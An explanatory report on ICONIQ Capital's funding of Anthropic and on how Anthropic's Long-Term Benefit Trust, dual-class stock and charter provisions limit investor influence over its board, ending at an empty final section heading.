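# ICONIQ's investment in Anthropic and the company's governance

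## Who is ICONIQ, and how much of Anthropic does it own?

ICONIQ Capital is a San Francisco investment firm that manages the fortunes of very rich families and runs funds that buy shares in young technology companies. In September 2025 it led a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, and by October 2026 it had invested more than $6 billion in the company. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

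Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and gave it an unusual structure. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board, so the amount ICONIQ has invested is a poor guide to its influence.

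### A wealth manager with its own venture funds

Divesh Makan co-founded ICONIQ after leaving Morgan Stanley in 2011, and for more than a decade he turned down nearly every request from journalists. Mathews (2024) got a rare look inside the firm for *Inside Iconiq Growth, one of Silicon Valley’s most mysterious venture capital funds*. ICONIQ's wealth management side then managed about $60 billion for fewer than 300 families, and the typical family had more than $1 billion in assets. Makan made his name managing money for Mark Zuckerberg and Dustin Moskovitz, two of Facebook's founders. Newspapers have also named Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as a client, though ICONIQ's partners would not discuss who their clients are.

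The venture arm, ICONIQ Growth, dates from 2013. Its first fund raised $509 million, and about two-thirds of its investors came from ICONIQ's wealth management business. By the seventh fund, which closed in 2024 at $5.75 billion, those clients supplied less than 20% of the capital. Investors in these funds, called limited partners, provide the money, and ICONIQ chooses the companies. A limited partner whose money is invested in Anthropic this way gains or loses with the share price but has no vote at the company.

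ICONIQ's investment in Anthropic, at more than $6 billion, is larger than the whole of that seventh fund, so the money must have come from several pools. Public accounts do not break it down. The firm has grown since 2024. FINTRX's *ICONIQ CAPITAL, LLC*, an undated profile in a database of investment advisers, lists total assets of $118 billion. ICONIQ has also invested in OpenAI, according to a Reuters list of Anthropic's backers that KSL published as *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*.

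### What a lead investor does, and what it buys

Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than running the company themselves. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves large commitments such as mergers or new issues of stock. An investor who wants to change a company's course needs directors who agree, enough votes to replace those who don't, or a contract that requires the company to get the investor's consent before taking certain steps.

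Founders and employees usually hold common stock, which carries a vote and a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. Investors in private funding rounds buy preferred stock. Usually, if the company closes or another company buys it, preferred holders can take back what they paid before common shareholders receive anything. They can also convert their shares into common stock when that would be worth more. Suppose a fund pays $1 billion for 1% of a company that later sells for $50 billion. With common stock the fund would receive $500 million, but with preferred stock it can claim its $1 billion back. Preferred holders often have the right to approve certain decisions, such as creating new stock that ranks ahead of theirs. When a company lists on a stock exchange, its preferred stock normally turns into common stock and most of these protections end.

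The lead investor in a round examines the company's accounts and contracts, negotiates the share price and terms, and commits a large sum. The other investors then mostly buy on the same terms. Leading a round can bring a board seat, especially when the company is young and has few offers. Spark Capital, a venture firm, led Anthropic's $450 million Series C round in May 2023 and gained a board seat, according to KSL. But a company with many willing investors can name a lead investor while giving up very little control. ICONIQ has no known seat on Anthropic's board, and the terms ICONIQ negotiated in 2025 are not public.

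ICONIQ was buying into a public benefit corporation (PBC). Directors of an ordinary American corporation work for the benefit of its shareholders, but a PBC's directors have to balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and the purpose in its charter. Anthropic's purpose, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ..." Axios thought this could lead some investors to discount the stock. The law sets no weights for the three interests, so directors have a lot of room for judgment, and it matters a good deal who chooses them. PBC status alone doesn't determine who does, and in most PBCs the shareholders elect the whole board, as they do in ordinary corporations.

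### Three rounds in nine months

ICONIQ knew Anthropic long before it invested. *Partnering with Anthropic*, ICONIQ's statement on the first of the three rounds, dates their first meeting to early 2023. It also says the firm introduced Anthropic's leaders to Fortune 500 executives and others, many of whom became customers.

ICONIQ first invested in Anthropic in the Series F round (companies label successive rounds by letter). On September 2, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion, which includes the new cash. ICONIQ led the round, and Fidelity Management & Research Company and Lightspeed Venture Partners co-led it.

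ICONIQ took a lesser role in the next two rounds. For the Series G of February 2026, Anthropic (2026) named Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue as leads, and ICONIQ as one of five co-leads. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) lists the same roles. For the Series H in May, Anthropic (2026) named four leads (Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia) and six co-leads, including ICONIQ. The Reuters list omits ICONIQ's role in the Series H, but ICONIQ's statement on the round confirms it. "Co-lead" has no fixed legal meaning. It ranks below "lead" in these two announcements, and nothing public shows what, if anything, ICONIQ negotiated in either round.

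| Round | Date | Raised | Post-money valuation | Share of company sold | ICONIQ's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | Lead, with two co-leads |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | One of five co-leads, under two leads |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | One of six co-leads, under four leads |

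The fifth column is the amount raised divided by the valuation. A single investor who bought the entire Series F would have received about 7% of Anthropic, but ICONIQ shared that round with more than twenty other investors. The Series G total includes part of an earlier pledge from Microsoft and Nvidia, and the Series H total includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed.

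ICONIQ also helped Anthropic reach other investors. In 2025 it organized a trip to the Middle East for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a handful of other executives, according to Bloomberg's *Secretive Wealth Manager to A-Listers Is Betting Billions on AI* (2026). They met investors including Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi. ICONIQ had managed the private wealth of high officials in the Middle East and Asia for over ten years. The Qatari fund later invested in Anthropic's Series F, and MGX co-led the Series G. They may well have invested without ICONIQ's help, since Anthropic had no shortage of offers by then.

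### Under two percent, or a little over

The most detailed figures on ICONIQ's stake come from people familiar with the matter who spoke to reporters in October 2026, shortly before Anthropic filed publicly for its listing. By their account, ICONIQ had invested more than $6 billion, its largest deal ever, and its stake was worth about $17 billion at the Series H valuation. That is about 1.8% of the $965 billion valuation. The Chinese financial site 金融界 carried the figures in *造富盛宴临近兑现* (2026). The original source appears to be a Bloomberg report of October 22, because *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) credits Bloomberg with several of the same numbers.

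| Investor | Invested | Value at the Series H valuation | Share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICONIQ | more than $6 billion | about $17 billion | about 1.8% |
| Menlo Ventures | more than $1 billion | $14 billion | under 2% |
| Lightspeed | not reported | not reported | under 2% |
| GIC | more than $4.5 billion | not reported | about 1% |
| Sequoia | $3 billion | not reported | about 1% |
| Spark Capital | $75 million | $7 billion | about 0.7% |

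The shares for ICONIQ and Spark are the reported value of each stake divided by $965 billion; the others are 金融界's figures. ICONIQ is near the top of the financial investors, but the figures are too imprecise to rank it against Menlo and Lightspeed. Spark is the only venture firm known to have a board seat, though its share is well under half of ICONIQ's and it invested about an eightieth as much. It bought in 2023, when investors valued Anthropic at about $5 billion. Investing early, when Anthropic needed backers, seems to have mattered more for getting a seat than the amount invested.

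ICONIQ owned a much larger share of the data company Snowflake. It invested $361 million over several years and held nearly 14% when Snowflake listed in 2020, as Mathews reported. It has spent about seventeen times as much on Anthropic for a share roughly an eighth the size. The stake is a larger part of ICONIQ's assets than it is of Anthropic, since $17 billion would be about a seventh of the $118 billion in assets that FINTRX lists for ICONIQ.

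No one has disclosed how much ICONIQ invested in the Series F, the round it led, but the totals set rough limits. Leaving aside shares issued outside the rounds, the share price rose 1.9 times between the Series F and the Series G (from a valuation of $183 billion to $350 billion before the new money) and 2.4 times between the Series G and the Series H (from $380 billion to $900 billion before the new money). A dollar invested in the Series F was therefore worth about $4.50 at the Series H price, and a dollar from the Series G about $2.40. For $6 billion spread over the three rounds to be worth $17 billion, between $1 billion and $3 billion of it must have gone into the Series F. ICONIQ therefore probably supplied at most about a quarter of that round and bought less than 2% of the company in it.

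The listing raised the value of ICONIQ's stake but made its percentage harder to determine. Quiroz-Gutierrez, again citing Bloomberg, valued the stake at more than $26 billion. Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. If ICONIQ's figure also reflects the offering price, its percentage depends on which shares are counted. Dina reported a company value of $1.6 trillion at the end of the first week on a "fully diluted" basis, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Counting those shares, ICONIQ owns about 1.7%. Quiroz-Gutierrez used a value of about $1.1 trillion, which seems to cover only shares already issued. Counting only those, ICONIQ owns closer to 2.4%. No venture firm owns more than 5% of Anthropic. Amazon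 and Google together own 28%, Lichtenberg (2026) reported on the day of the listing in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

### What ICONIQ has said about Anthropic

ICONIQ published a statement with each of the three rounds, and Makan added a comment to Anthropic's own announcement of the Series F. He said the investment "reflects our belief in their values" and described Claude as "guided by leaders truly focused on the long term." ICONIQ's first statement praised Amodei for clearly seeing the risks of AI as well as its promise. *Deepening our Partnership with Anthropic*, which accompanied the Series G, praised the company's "leading responsibility" and "mission-driven culture." The third statement, *Tripling Down on Anthropic*, carries the line "Written by Claude, edited by humans." It credited Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, with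 a long-term orientation that it called increasingly rare.

ICONIQ did not mention the Trust, or that Anthropic is a PBC, in any of the three texts. That is weak evidence of what the firm thinks of either. The texts are promotional, written for company founders and executives, and mostly about products and revenue, and a firm about to commit billions of dollars will have had lawyers read the charter. Still, when ICONIQ explained publicly why Anthropic deserves trust, it cited the people in charge and satisfied customers, not the arrangements that would constrain those people or their successors. The firm declined to comment on its stake in October 2026, and its view of the Trust, if it has one, is not on record.

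## How does the Long-Term Benefit Trust limit shareholders' control?

Anthropic's founders did not think PBC status was enough, because it gives the public no way to hold directors to account. In its 2023 announcement of the Trust, Anthropic pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. Stockholders could still vote out a director who lawfully gave up revenue for safety.

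Anthropic expected this to matter more in AI than in most industries because of externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over its terms, but the general public can't. The company intended the Trust for rare, extreme events and did not expect it to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The founders therefore changed who chooses the directors, to give leaders a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks even when that meant releasing them after competitors.

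### One share that elects most of the board

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains its legal form. An ordinary trust holds property for beneficiaries, such as someone's children, who can take the trustees to court. The Trust is a "purpose trust", a form Delaware allows that has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, and its purpose is the same as Anthropic's. Five trustees make its decisions. A Delaware trust institution serves alongside them as administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the Trust under Delaware law.

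The Trust has no beneficiaries to enforce the trust agreement, so that right belongs to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough percentage of the company for long enough. Morley and colleagues don't give the required percentage or length of time, so it is unclear whether a stake the size of ICONIQ's would help a group qualify. The AI Lab Watch blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* raised the worry that stockholders could use this right to subvert the Trust. It seems more likely that stockholders could ask a court to make the trustees follow the Trust's own rules but could not tell them whom to elect.

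The Trust's power over the board comes from its Class T stock, which Anthropic created at the close of the Series C round in 2023. Anthropic merged every 1,000 Class T shares into one on September 17, 2026, leaving a single share, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share has no expiration date. It carries no economic rights and no vote on general shareholder matters, but it lets the trustees elect and remove the Class T directors.

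The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the listing documents cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A trustee who thought a new model too dangerous could advise the board against releasing it, and the trustees together could replace directors who disagreed, but they could not block the release themselves. It also isn't certain that a release decision would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement that it do so.

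Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of some company actions. In the charter that AI Lab Watch read in 2024, Anthropic had to give the trustees five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock with 50% or more of the total voting power. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that a later version also covered the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model. The trustees can't veto these actions, so they would have to stop them through the directors they elect, and five days is not long for that. The 50% threshold is also high. ICONIQ's round, the Series F, came to about 7% of the company in total, so it would not have required notice. AI Lab Watch suggested 2% as a better threshold but said it didn't know how much of a burden that would be for the company.

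On other matters, the trustees rely on information they request. A separate agreement lets them ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

### Trustees who choose their successors

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of the nonprofit Effective Ventures. Since then, the trustees have been able to appoint their own successors. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Morley and colleagues present the short term as a way to make trustees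 answer to one another. It also means a majority of trustees could change the Trust's membership fairly quickly.

Shareholders have no vote on who becomes a trustee, but the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. At the time of the listing, the trustees also had to notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee in advance, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

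By October 2026 Shah, the chair, was the only one of the first five trustees still serving. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined that summer; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose appointment Anthropic announced that month. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic while they serve, but they can go straight from the Trust to a job at the company, as Cuéllar did.

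### Seats the Trust was slow to fill

The Trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then a majority of three, as time passed or as the company raised more money. The charter set the last step for May 24, 2027, or for eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. AI Lab Watch calculated that the Trust would gain the right to a second seat in July 2024 and, because of the fundraising, to a third that November, about two and a half years before the fixed date.

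The trustees took much longer to use that right. They had planned to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, a software executive, until May 2024. The table lists everyone who sat on the board between the Series F and late October 2026, three weeks before the listing.

| Director | Who elects the seat | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
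| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders | Throughout |
| Daniela Amodei, president | Common stockholders | Throughout |
| Yasmin Razavi, Spark Capital | Voting preferred stockholders | Throughout |
| Jay Kreps | The Trust | May 2024 to May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The Trust | From May 2025 |
| Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft | The Trust (inferred) | From February 2026 |
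| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | The Trust | From April 2026 |
| Vacant, formerly Kreps | The Trust | From May 2026 |

The second column follows loops's account of the board in October 2026. Anthropic did not announce who appointed Liddell, and loops worked it out by elimination.

When ICONIQ first invested, in September 2025, the Trust had elected two of the five directors, although it had apparently been entitled to elect three for the previous ten months. Both Amodeis were on the board, but the 2024 charter gave common stockholders only one seat. If that charter was still in force, one of them held a seat that the Trust could have filled.

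In February 2026 the Trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors, and Liddell joined the board that month. Narasimhan's appointment on April 14 gave Trust-elected directors a majority for the first time, about 17 months after the date AI Lab Watch had calculated. The majority lasted only weeks because Kreps stepped down in May, which loops presumed was over a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty in late October.

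The Trust's share of the directors in office rose from 40% before ICONIQ invested to 57% in April, then fell to 50% in May. The share it was entitled to hardly changed, going from three of five to four of seven. There is no sign here that ICONIQ's investment reduced the number of seats the Trust held, and the trustees' own delays did more to keep it short of a majority.

While Anthropic was preparing its listing, the board had three of the Trust's directors and three others. The Trust's directors could not outvote the other three, and the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. The trustees could have ended the even split at any time by electing another director.

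### Could stockholders overrule the trustees?

From the start, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and described these provisions as "failsafe". Morley and colleagues list this override as one of three ways to make a major change. The trustees could also agree on one with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. The supermajority needed for the override was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and the company gained experience with the Trust.

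Neither account gave numbers. AI Lab Watch found some in 2024 by ordering Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware. Stockholders had to meet one of two tests to change the parts of the charter that protect the Trust, and both tests became stricter in November 2025.

| Period | Separate votes, all required | Or a single combined vote |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of all voting power |
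| From November 2025 | At least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock | At least 85% of all voting power |

Neither test counted non-voting preferred stock, and the combined vote also excluded the Trust's Class T stock. The separate votes gave each group a veto, so investors could not succeed without the founders. The combined vote guaranteed no group a veto, so investors could have met that test over the founders' objections if they held enough of the votes. The public record does not show how the votes were divided.

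ICONIQ first invested about two months before the stricter tests were due to begin. If its preferred stock carried votes, those votes would have counted in either test. But ICONIQ owned less than 2% of the company, so it could have changed the outcome only if the vote was very close.

Changing the same parts of the charter required meeting one of these tests and also getting approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of five that means four directors, so at the time of the Series F at least one of the Trust's two directors would have had to agree. On a full board of seven it means six. AI Lab Watch found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of an override that stockholders could use on their own, and guessed that the actual override might be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The post also warned that its author lacked the background to spot a well-hidden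 loophole.

Anthropic amended the charter in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that would let other shareholders override the Trust. Class T stock could become ordinary common stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes consented. From this, loops concluded that any means of dismantling the Trust had to be in the trust agreement. But the amendment may not have removed any power to override the Trust. AI Lab Watch had already noticed wording in the 2024 charter under which the Class T stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it. AI Lab Watch and loops may have read similar language differently.

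The listing brought another new charter, and it is unclear whether a supermajority of stockholders can still override the trustees under it. The answer would be in the full charter and the trust agreement. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, which leaves room for exceptions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock to end or pass to someone else, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." Directors would then still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Stokel-Walker describes any change to the structure as very difficult because several parties would have to agree.

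If such an override survives, outside investors probably can't use it alone. Since the listing, the founders have held 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so outside investors would fall short of half even if they all voted together. If the old 85% threshold still applied and the founders' votes counted toward it, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the votes attached to Class A stock.

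### One seat that employees can decide

The listing also added a check on the Trust's power over one of the four directors it elects. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), citing TechCrunch, describes the procedure. When the Trust names this "designated" director, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision. If it does, Anthropic's employees vote on the decision. For this purpose, employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and carries votes on only a few matters.

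The designated director can decide who has the majority on the seven-member board, because the founders' votes are enough to elect three directors and the Trust can choose another three without interference. According to 凤凰网, the committee and the employees can reject the Trust's candidate for that seat but can't propose their own.

Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, sits on the nominating committee, which can refuse the Trust's choice of director. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. But the Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" and exempts it from this rule, so Amodei can serve on the committee.

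In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The procedure for the designated director fits that description if the committee sides with the founders, though Mowshowitz may have had a broader power in mind. Unlike the trustees, many employees own Anthropic stock and stand to gain when its price rises. Outside shareholders such as ICONIQ have no part in the procedure.

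## What rights do ICONIQ and other investors have?

Until the listing, holders of voting preferred stock elected one member of Anthropic's board, the preferred director. loops assumed Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital held that post in October 2026. ICONIQ has no known board seat.

ICONIQ owned more than twice as much of Anthropic as Spark did, so it could have outvoted Spark if both had voting stock and were free to choose. They may not have been free to choose, because investors in private companies usually sign a voting agreement, a contract in which they promise to vote for directors picked by particular investors or founders. Anthropic's charter referred to such an agreement, which defined the preferred director's post. If the agreement let Spark name the director, as is common for an early lead investor, ICONIQ would have had to vote for Spark's candidate. ICONIQ may also have had no vote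 at all, because some of Anthropic's preferred stock was non-voting and no public information shows which kind ICONIQ bought.

Razavi did not have to follow instructions from Spark or any other investor. Directors of a Delaware company owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, whoever elected them.

### What the preferred director could block

Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the preferred director. Anthropic listed those decisions in an agreement that it kept private. On the five-member board of September 2025, three votes came to only 60%, so three directors could approve such a decision only if Razavi was one of them. Razavi could not block a decision alone but could with one other director.

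On a board of seven, the same rule would have required five votes. The Trust's four directors could have outvoted the other three on ordinary business, but would have needed a vote from Razavi or another director for anything on the private list. How much this mattered depends on what was on the list. At other startups, similar lists often include large loans, deals with insiders and the sale of important technology.

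By October 2026 the charter no longer contained the rule. The only power loops still found there for the preferred director concerned new stock. Preferred stock often comes with anti-dilution protection, which lets its holders convert into more common shares if the company later issues stock cheaply. Companies usually exempt stock set aside for employees, but at Anthropic some exemptions, such as one for a new employee option plan, required the preferred director's approval. Without that approval, a simple majority of the board could still issue the stock, but preferred shareholders might then receive extra shares at the expense of founders and employees. ICONIQ would probably have gained from that protection as a preferred shareholder, even though it did not choose the director.

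The preferred director may have had further powers under the investors' rights agreement, a contract between Anthropic and its investors. loops thought this likely but could not check, because the agreement was still private in early October.

### The contracts that investors sign

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an American trade group, publishes model contracts that many startups adapt. NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2024) begins with a note on the subjects that these agreements most often cover:

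- Information rights let investors see financial statements and other reports that a private company does not publish.
- Registration rights let investors ask the company to register their shares with regulators, so that they can sell them to the public.
- Pre-emptive rights let investors buy part of later funding rounds, normally enough to keep their percentage of the company.
- Covenants are promises about how the company will act after the deal closes.

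A lead investor may also negotiate for a board observer, who attends meetings but can't vote. These rights are usual, but ICONIQ isn't confirmed to have any of them.

An ordinary pre-emptive right would not explain how much ICONIQ bought after the Series F. ICONIQ probably put between $1 billion and $3 billion into that round, which would have bought at most about 1.6% of the company. Keeping a 1.6% stake through the next two rounds, which together raised $95 billion, would have cost about $1.5 billion, but ICONIQ seems to have spent at least $3 billion on them. Anthropic therefore chose to sell ICONIQ at least twice as much stock as it had to, unless ICONIQ had negotiated an unusually generous right.

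While Anthropic was private, most of what outsiders could learn about its investors came from other companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, counted 999 regulatory filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, none of them by Anthropic. Amazon and Google had to report on their large investments to their shareholders because they are listed companies, but ICONIQ is private and did not have to.

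The listing made many of the contracts public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus in October, including an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and the agreements that govern the Trust and the founders' company. It does not list a voting agreement by that name. Companies usually end their voting agreements when they go public, so Anthropic may not have had to file its own.

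ICONIQ may well be named in the investors' rights agreement, since such contracts normally list the investors who are party to them. Being listed would by itself give ICONIQ only the same rights as the other listed investors. A special right for ICONIQ would more likely be in a side letter, a separate contract with a single investor, and no such letter is publicly known.

Most rights under these agreements normally end when a company lists. Information rights lose much of their purpose once the company has to publish its accounts, and pre-emptive rights would get in the way of selling stock to the public. Registration rights usually continue for some years, because large holders still need help selling. Anthropic's existing shareholders sold only about 24 million, or 2%, of the 1.127 billion Class A shares that Anthropic (2026) reported sold in the offering.

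### Five classes of stock

The cover of Anthropic's S-1 lists five classes of common stock and no preferred stock, so ICONIQ's preferred shares have almost certainly become common stock. They are probably Class A shares, because Anthropic describes the holders of the non-voting Class N stock as "primarily strategic business partners."

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
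| A | Public shareholders, the co-founders and probably ICONIQ | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Trust (one share) | No | Elects the Class T directors, who are four of the seven |
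| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |

When the preferred stock ended, so did the separate election of the preferred director, and outside investors lost the one board seat they could fill. The Trust kept its four seats. Zinner explains that the general vote now decides the other three, and the founders' single Class F share is enough to win each of them. Razavi can stay on the board after the seat next comes up for election only if the founders want that. Popular AI points out that the Trust and the founders' company can together elect every director.

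Many technology founders keep control after a listing. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg took from finance professor Jay Ritter. The founders usually own shares with extra votes, often ten each, and their control shrinks as they sell or give those shares away. By contrast, Anthropic's Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however much new stock the company issues and however little the founders own. Anthropic's seven co-founders can therefore give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do, without losing control of that vote.

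The co-founders could lose control in two ways. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. That would double the weight of ICONIQ's shares, but it can't happen while all seven co-founders remain and each votes yes or no, because one side will always have a majority. The Class F share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company. Class A holders would then elect the three directors.

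### Amazon and Google own far more and vote less

After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and Google 13.4%, both entirely in Class N. Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares, according to *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But it can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%, a cap it chose not to waive for the listing. The cap presumably uses a broader count of shares, since Amazon already owns more than 12% of the outstanding stock.

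Google and six other companies, most of them suppliers of chips or computing capacity, bought another 313 million Class N shares in a private sale alongside the offering. They paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for Class A, so they apparently placed very little value on a Class A vote. This makes sense because the founders can win any general vote. Class N stock also generally becomes Class A when its owner sells to an unaffiliated buyer, so the companies give up nothing on resale.

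Class N holders can vote where the law requires it. Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would make that class's rights worse. Amazon and Google appear to own most of the Class N stock, so together they could probably block an amendment that harmed it. ICONIQ would have only a few percent of the votes in a similar vote by Class A holders. Amazon and Google also supply and finance Anthropic under contracts that may give them more influence than any vote.

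### How many votes ICONIQ has

Before the listing, one way for stockholders to change the Trust's protections required 85% of the combined vote. If ICONIQ's 1.8% of the company carried 1.8% of the votes, it would have needed allies with another 83.2% to pass a change, or more than 13.2% to block one.

The alternative was a set of separate votes, in which a little over 25% of one group of voting preferred stock was enough to block a change. Anthropic sold about 20% of the company in the Series F, G and H rounds combined, after allowing for dilution. If the group had consisted only of that stock, and all of it had carried votes, ICONIQ would have held about 9% of the group. Even if the separate votes had been blocked, stockholders could still have tried the combined vote.

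ICONIQ's votes since the listing depend on how much of Anthropic's stock is Class A. Amazon and Google own 28% of the outstanding stock as Class N, and the other buyers in the private sale own at least another 1.5%. That leaves at most about 70% for Class A. Suppose ICONIQ owns 2.4% of the issued shares, the higher of the two estimates of its stake, and all of them are Class A:

- ICONIQ has 2.4 ÷ 70, or about 3.4%, of the Class A votes.
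- Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, so ICONIQ has 3.4% of 49.9%, or about 1.7% of the total.

At the lower, fully diluted estimate of 1.7%, and with Class A still at 70% of the stock, ICONIQ would have about 1.2% of the general vote. If Class A is less than 70% of the stock, ICONIQ's share of the vote is slightly higher. Under any of these assumptions, ICONIQ has no vote for the Class T directors.

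The co-founders have more than the 50.1% attached to the Class F share because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, those shares add roughly nine percentage points.

| Holder | Share of outstanding stock | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | about 13% | about 59% |
| Amazon | 14.6% | none |
| Google | 13.4% | none |
| ICONIQ | about 2.4% | about 1.7% |

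The figures for the co-founders and ICONIQ are estimates that treat Class A as 70% of the stock. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under proxies that Rijo describes as irrevocable. Even if every other Class A holder sided with ICONIQ, they would have about 41% of the vote. Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

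Better figures for ICONIQ may appear soon. Large investment managers must report their US-listed stock holdings every quarter, and the reports for the end of 2026 are due in February 2027.

### Who can sue the directors

Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still sue if they think the directors have failed in their balancing duty under PBC law. At a private company, Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires the shareholders who sue to own at least 2% of the outstanding shares between them. At a listed company, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

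Before the listing, ICONIQ's reported stake of about 1.8% would have fallen just short of the 2% needed to sue. But that figure probably counts shares not yet issued, so ICONIQ may have owned more than 2% of the outstanding shares. If it didn't, it could have sued jointly with another investor, such as Spark, whose 0.7% would have been enough.

Since the listing, a firm of ICONIQ's size has easily met the threshold. Two percent of Anthropic's issued stock is worth about $22 billion, so the lower $2 million test applies. That is about 24,100 shares at the offering price, and ICONIQ's stake is worth about 13,000 times as much. Many far smaller investors now qualify too. The Trust probably does not qualify on its own, because its one Class T share has no economic rights and no market price.

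Such a case would be hard to win, whether the shareholder argued that the directors had neglected the public purpose or that they had given up too much profit for it. Delaware law protects directors who made an informed decision in which they had no personal interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Most companies' charters also shield directors from paying damages for this kind of mistake, so a shareholder who won would be more likely to get a court order against the decision than money.

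Delaware requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects, which would give them some evidence for a lawsuit. The minimum holding applies only to suits over the balancing duty, so an investor who believed that directors had enriched themselves, or that Anthropic had misled buyers of its stock, could sue with a much smaller stake.

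## Does investor pressure weaken Anthropic's safety governance?

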